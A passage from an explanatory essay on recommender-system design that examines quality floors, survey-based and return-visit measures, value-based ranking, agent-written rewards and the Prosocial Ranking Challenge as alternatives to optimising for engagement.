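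A minimum threshold is also a guarantee about the average user. If 1% of the content shown is unwanted, 95% of people could see none of it while the other 5% find that a fifth of their feed is unwanted. For harms that build up, it makes more sense to limit how much the worst-affected users see. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

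A floor can be too high for the material available. In the six-post catalogue, a quality floor of 0.65 combined with the topic rule leaves only posts B and E to fill three places, and a floor of 0.85 leaves no posts at all. Jannach and Abdollahpouri describe the same problem in hotel search. If no room costs under $100 and lies within five kilometres of the centre, the system can relax one of the conditions. Simon similarly expected people who can't find anything satisfactory to lower their aspirations or search more widely.

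When too few posts meet the floor, searching further is better for a feed than lowering the floor automatically, because an automatic floor would drop during a breaking news story, when rumours outnumber reliable reports. The platform could also show a shorter feed. De Toni and colleagues propose filling the gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged, but only 2.6% of the videos in their data were repeats, so users may not want many more.

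### Who sets the number, and why a platform would accept it

Users know best what they don't want to see, and a system like De Toni and colleagues' could let each person choose a limit. But few would do so, so whoever picks the default would set the limit for nearly everyone. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control beyond following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

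The platform normally sets the thresholds, and it has the data but also a stake in where they are set. It may still accept some loss to maintain quality. People at the workshop generally believed that many kinds of quality measure increase long-term retention, and Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics as further reasons to care about quality. Holding secondary measures steady also lets engineers compare models fairly. Chang and colleagues point out that if a new model raises the main measure while a secondary one falls, the team can't tell whether the model is better or has just traded one for the other.

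These motives are weakest where a floor would help users most but cause a lasting loss of revenue. In those cases, an outside body, such as a regulator, would have to set the floor. It would do better to limit how often users experience a defined harm than to require a minimum quality score. An auditor can check the rate of harm by surveying users, whereas the platform designed the scale for the quality score and can change it.

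## Can a better measure replace engagement?

A floor keeps out the worst items, but the system still has to rank the rest. A more ambitious remedy is to replace engagement with a measure closer to user welfare. Candidates include survey answers, return visits, preferences inferred from the timing of those visits, and the values that posts express.

### Predicting survey answers

Surveys ask users directly, but few people answer. Kuaishou shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond less than 2% of the time, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

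A ranker needs a score for every candidate, so companies use a model to predict the survey answers they don't have, as YouTube does for "valued watchtime". Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It converts their replies to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranker's predictions of behaviour, and its output is added to the final ranking formula. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost, and those with low predicted interest move down.

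When Meta's earlier rule of thumb classed a video as matching a viewer's interests, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Viewers evidently noticed the difference, although more than a third of the model's matches are still wrong. The survey question is also narrow, since someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches their interests.

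Li and colleagues at Kuaishou worried that the huge volume of behavioural data would swamp the few survey answers during training. They gave the answers their own set of parameters in the model, then used them to adjust the main ranker with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a technique from language-model training. In its standard form, the technique minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(x^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

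Here x⁺ is a video the user preferred to x⁻, π is the model's probability of recommending a video, and π_ref is the reference model's probability. β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model matches the reference, the loss is 0.69. If it doubles the preferred video's probability and halves the other's, with β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

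The Kuaishou team reports consistent gains in satisfaction measures from live tests. To check the survey answers, the team compared them with behaviour and found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying. That is reassuring, but a survey is most useful where its answers differ from what behaviour suggests. The question also appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it misses people who disliked a video and left sooner. It measures satisfaction only at that moment, so it can't show whether someone who was satisfied with each of 200 videos later regretted spending the evening on them.

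Asking people before they choose may work better. On the film-rating site MovieLens, members guessed how they would rate particular films. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that one such guess predicted the later rating better than all the machine signals combined, and that adding it to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. Summaries of a member's earlier guesses could not replace a guess about the film itself. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, by contrast, people's written instructions predicted slightly worse than their past choices did. People may find it easier to judge a particular film than to describe their general tastes.

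However, most of the MovieLens prompts went unanswered. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes the same problem with weekly surveys at a research news service, even after the service cut them to one question per subject. Its developers were considering paying people to respond.

### Return visits

A platform can track every user's return visits without surveys. In the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the deliberate System 2 decides whether to open the app, so return visits are a better guide to welfare than session length. But return visits take time to observe, and the platform cannot easily tell which of the hundreds of items a user saw brought them back. Companies therefore look for earlier signs that a user will return.

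*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest chose its signs of more frequent use. The researchers studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for behaviour that predicted this change. Given one person who made the change and one who didn't, their model correctly picked the one who did 65% to 70% of the time.

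People who clicked on more Pins were more likely to become regular users, but only because they had seen more Pins. Someone who usually clicks on 10 Pins out of 100 might one day click on 20 out of 400, which doubles their clicks but halves their click rate. When measured by rates like this, clicking and light browsing across many subjects predicted less future use, while saving Pins and following a trail of related ones still predicted more.

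Pinterest's engineers call such a trail a "rabbit hole", and reward recommendations that start a productive one. If r_i is the value of the user's action i steps after the recommendation, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r_i$$

where γ reduces the credit for later actions. With γ at 0.9, a save worth 1 at the second step and a download worth 2 at the fourth add up to 0.90 + 1.46 = 2.36. The ranker predicts rewards like this for each candidate and adds them to its weighted sum. On the home feed, rewarding downloads and screenshots in this way increased "successful sessions", meaning visits with at least one action such as a save or a search, by 0.36%. Another reward favours Pins unlike anything in the user's established interests, and it increased the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of use by 0.18%.

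Netflix builds its long-term aims into training instead. Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a language model that reads a text account of a member's viewing history and ranks the catalogue. Separate reward models give each past engagement a weight ω, and the ranking part of the training loss is in essence

$$L = -\sum_n \omega_n \log P(i_n \mid x_n)$$

where x_n describes the member and the occasion, and i_n is the title they engaged with. A play with a weight of 2 therefore counts as much as two plays with a weight of 1. The weights are higher for engagements that tend to lead to return visits, wider exploration of the catalogue or sustained use. Other rewards balance films, games and podcasts to suit the business.

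Netflix calls the first group proxies for long-term satisfaction, but all of them are estimated from behaviour. GenRec raised Netflix's core metric by 0.006% in a four-week test on about 10% of its traffic. The test compared a whole new ranker with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the reward weights contributed.

Meta has combined surveys with retention. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A model predicts the probability p̂ of a positive answer, and the ranker adjusts its score:

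$$\text{score} = \text{base} + \alpha\,[\hat p > 0.76] - \beta\,[\hat p < 0.38]\,(0.38 - \hat p)$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.5, a video with a p̂ of 0.80 gains 0.05, one with 0.50 is unaffected, and one with 0.18 loses 0.10. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

Bakhshi and colleagues also compared three survey questions by how well they predicted whether someone would return the next day. Without a survey, their model was right 78% of the time. The question about returning raised that to 83%, but asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time made no difference. The researchers count this in favour of the question about returning. But "worth your time" is arguably closer to welfare, and a company that chose survey questions by how well they predict retention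 would drop it.

### Separating impulse from benefit

People also return on impulse. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two motives by timing. They assume that an impulsive pull fades quickly, while the pull of a useful visit lasts. The rate at which a user opens the app at time t is then

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left[\alpha_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + \alpha_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')}\right], \qquad \beta_2 < \beta_1$$

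The base rate is μ, and the sum runs over past visits at times t′. Each visit directly triggers an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through benefit, and the two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂. In an invented example, the impulsive effect fades at a rate of 2 a day and the useful one at 0.1 a day:

| Content of the visit | α₁ | α₂ | Return visits triggered within a day | Return visits triggered later |
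|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Skiing lessons | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Both visits trigger 0.7 more on average, so a recommender that counted returns would treat them as equal, but the timing of the returns distinguishes them. In the full model, α₁ and α₂ depend on how well the visit's content matches two separate sets of tastes, one for System 1 and one for System 2. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a platform with enough data on visits can infer both sets. It can then recommend what suits System 2.

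The proof assumes that the model describes people correctly, and the researchers tested it only on synthetic data. They also say that the model leaves out long-term addiction. That is a serious gap because habits fade slowly too, so an ingrained habit of checking the app would look like lasting benefit. In the phone-use experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, people still used social media less six weeks after the payments for cutting down had stopped. The measure could also underrate useful content, since a video that teaches someone to fix a tap may help them a lot and give them no reason to come back.

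### Ranking by chosen values

Language models can assess what a post expresses before anyone has reacted to it, so a ranker can use that information as well as engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's overall score is the weighted sum of its value scores.

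Suppose a post about neighbours repairing a playground scores 5 for caring and 1 for achievement, and a post about a promotion scores 0 and 6. For a user who weights caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5, the posts' total scores are 4.5 and −3. For a user with those weights swapped, the totals are −1.5 and 6. GPT-4o's labels were slightly closer to the average human label than an individual person's were, with an average error of 0.95 compared with 1.07.

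In an experiment in March 2025, 141 X users compared two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked version in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised feeds ranked for caring 89.7% of the time, but did no better than chance with feeds ranked for avoiding upsetting others. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the result 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more.

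So people can tell that the controls have an effect, which isn't true of many platform settings. But the experiments tested whether people could identify the feed that reflected the chosen values, not which feed they preferred or felt better after reading. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the value-based order and X's, and concluded that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion, because sorting posts by length might also give an order unrelated to X's. All the posts came from feeds X had already selected, so the value-based ranking could ignore relevance without making the feed much worse. If it ranked every post on X, a kind post about a stranger's cat could outrank news from a friend.

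### When agents write the reward

For each of these measures, engineers must choose weights, thresholds and definitions, and they have traditionally tested a few options at a time. At YouTube, language-model agents now do much of this work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes a fast loop and a slower one. In the fast loop, an agent searches user logs for promising signals, writes a new reward function, and scores it by, for example, how well the resulting model predicts long viewing. In the slower loop, the system runs live tests of the best candidates and judges them by the company's main business metrics, within guardrails. People supply the initial idea and review the results.

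The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months. One reward the agents wrote added a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site, and it raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. The agents also tuned four numbers in an existing reward and gained as much in two weeks, after people had spent months looking for settings that improved both of the company's target metrics.

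Testing changes faster produces more lucky results. If a team tests 100 worthless changes a week, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, about two or three will pass every week. A team testing ten a week would see one about every four weeks. Repeating the test on new users would catch most of these flukes.

Repeating a test can't catch a change that reliably raises the metric without helping anyone. Launching the best of 1,000 ideas instead of the best of ten is roughly like keeping the top 0.1% instead of the top 10%. In the power-law example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, this stricter selection removed most of the gain from ranking, but it did no damage when the errors had thinner tails. Faster search therefore raises the risk of over-optimisation, but how much depends on the measure. With a good measure of welfare, the same agents would find improvements sooner.

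Outsiders will find YouTube's measure hard to judge because the paper doesn't name its main metrics. It describes the aim sometimes as long-term satisfaction and sometimes as long-term engagement. It also notes that a model can get better at maximising a badly defined reward while satisfaction falls. Agents that search for whatever predicts engagement will tend to find more engagement signals, as they did here.

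### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of alternative targets ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

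| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that cut against stereotypes of the two parties |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
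| Add News | Inserted news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible and politically varied sources |

Averaged over all five, the results were:

| Outcome | Change compared with usual ranking |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (polarisation index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
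| Reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations (slightly worse) |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for political violence | No significant change |

The fall in polarisation was small, and it was one of ten main outcomes, any of which could have looked significant by chance. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X. Two rankers each had a significant effect on its own: "Add News" (−0.044) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042).

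The loss of viewing time was also small, with the three changes adding up to about 15 seconds a day. On X, polarisation fell while use rose, which suggests that X had not already found the best possible balance between the two. Stray and colleagues say more generally that we can't assume every platform has found it. That is a fair conclusion, but time is only part of what a platform sells. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, the number of advertisements people saw on Facebook fell much more sharply than the time they spent there.

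Users' reported experiences also worsened, most with Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064), though not significantly with Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives two possible reasons. The rankers had not gone through a cycle of user testing, and more news about the other side may be depressing. Reducing hostility may be good for a country even if it makes Facebook slightly duller, so a ranker that aims for it does not necessarily serve the user.

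The lack of an effect on well-being is not surprising. Even leaving Facebook for six weeks had improved a similar index only slightly, and this experiment changed only desktop feeds, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, partly because creators would make more constructive posts. But creators might instead learn which phrases the classifier mislabels as compassionate. Members of the team are now building open-source recommenders for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose their feeds, and this work could provide evidence on how creators would respond.

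### Is every new measure another proxy?

These alternatives to engagement are also proxies. Users may return out of habit or because all their friends are still on the app. A predicted survey answer is a guess, based largely on behaviour, at what a user would say while distracted. A score for caring measures what a post expresses, but the reader may find a high-scoring post cloying.

But El-Mhamdi and Hoang's thick-tailed example showed that a better proxy lets a platform select harder before the selection goes wrong, although it does not make unlimited selection safe.

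Combining measures can help if their errors differ. Suppose two measures each have a correlation of 0.8 with welfare. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two has a correlation of 0.88 with welfare. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the average reaches only 0.81. Watch time, likes and return visits all rise with habit and temptation, so adding a third or fourth measure of this kind helps little. A survey is more likely to add new information. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) examines this kind of problem in short videos. It compares a ranking based on an average of several behavioural predictions with one based on questionnaire answers, and treats the disagreement between them as bias.

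Averaging measures is also weak protection against rare, enormous errors, because a single one can dominate the average. Requiring a post to reach a minimum score on each measure works better. If each of two measures has a one in 1,000 chance of wildly overrating a harmful post, and their errors are independent, both will overrate only one in a million harmful posts on average.

Auditing means checking the system against a measure it doesn't optimise. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 79% in the share of satisfied viewers, a company would need about 26,000 survey answers from each group. At Kuaishou's response rate, that takes at least 260 million video views per group, which is feasible for a large platform but not for most outsiders. Bakhshi and colleagues weight their survey answers so that the people who respond resemble other users in age, region and activity. Weighting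 can't correct for differences the company hasn't recorded, such as being too fed up to answer, and the surveys miss people who have already deleted the app.

An audit measure also stops being independent once engineers use it to choose between versions. A company could use it rarely, to block a launch or order a review, and never to pick the winner among thousands of candidates. This limits optimisation for the measure, but the company also learns less from it.

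Revising a measure can address faults that only appear later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on updating a proxy requires the designer to know what the current proxy leaves out, and Pinterest provides a practical example. The company introduced a penalty for Pins that people open and abandon within a second. Early results on the home feed looked good, but longer measurement showed that less regular users were engaging less and returning less often. These users tended to decide faster, so Wang and colleagues cut their threshold to half a second. In a month-long test of this change, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, people hid and reported fewer Pins, and the trends were positive for both groups.

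Pinterest caught the fault because the company was counting visits and the fault drove people away. If the penalty had made the same people enjoy Pinterest less but use it just as often, the visit counts would not have shown that the penalty needed revising.
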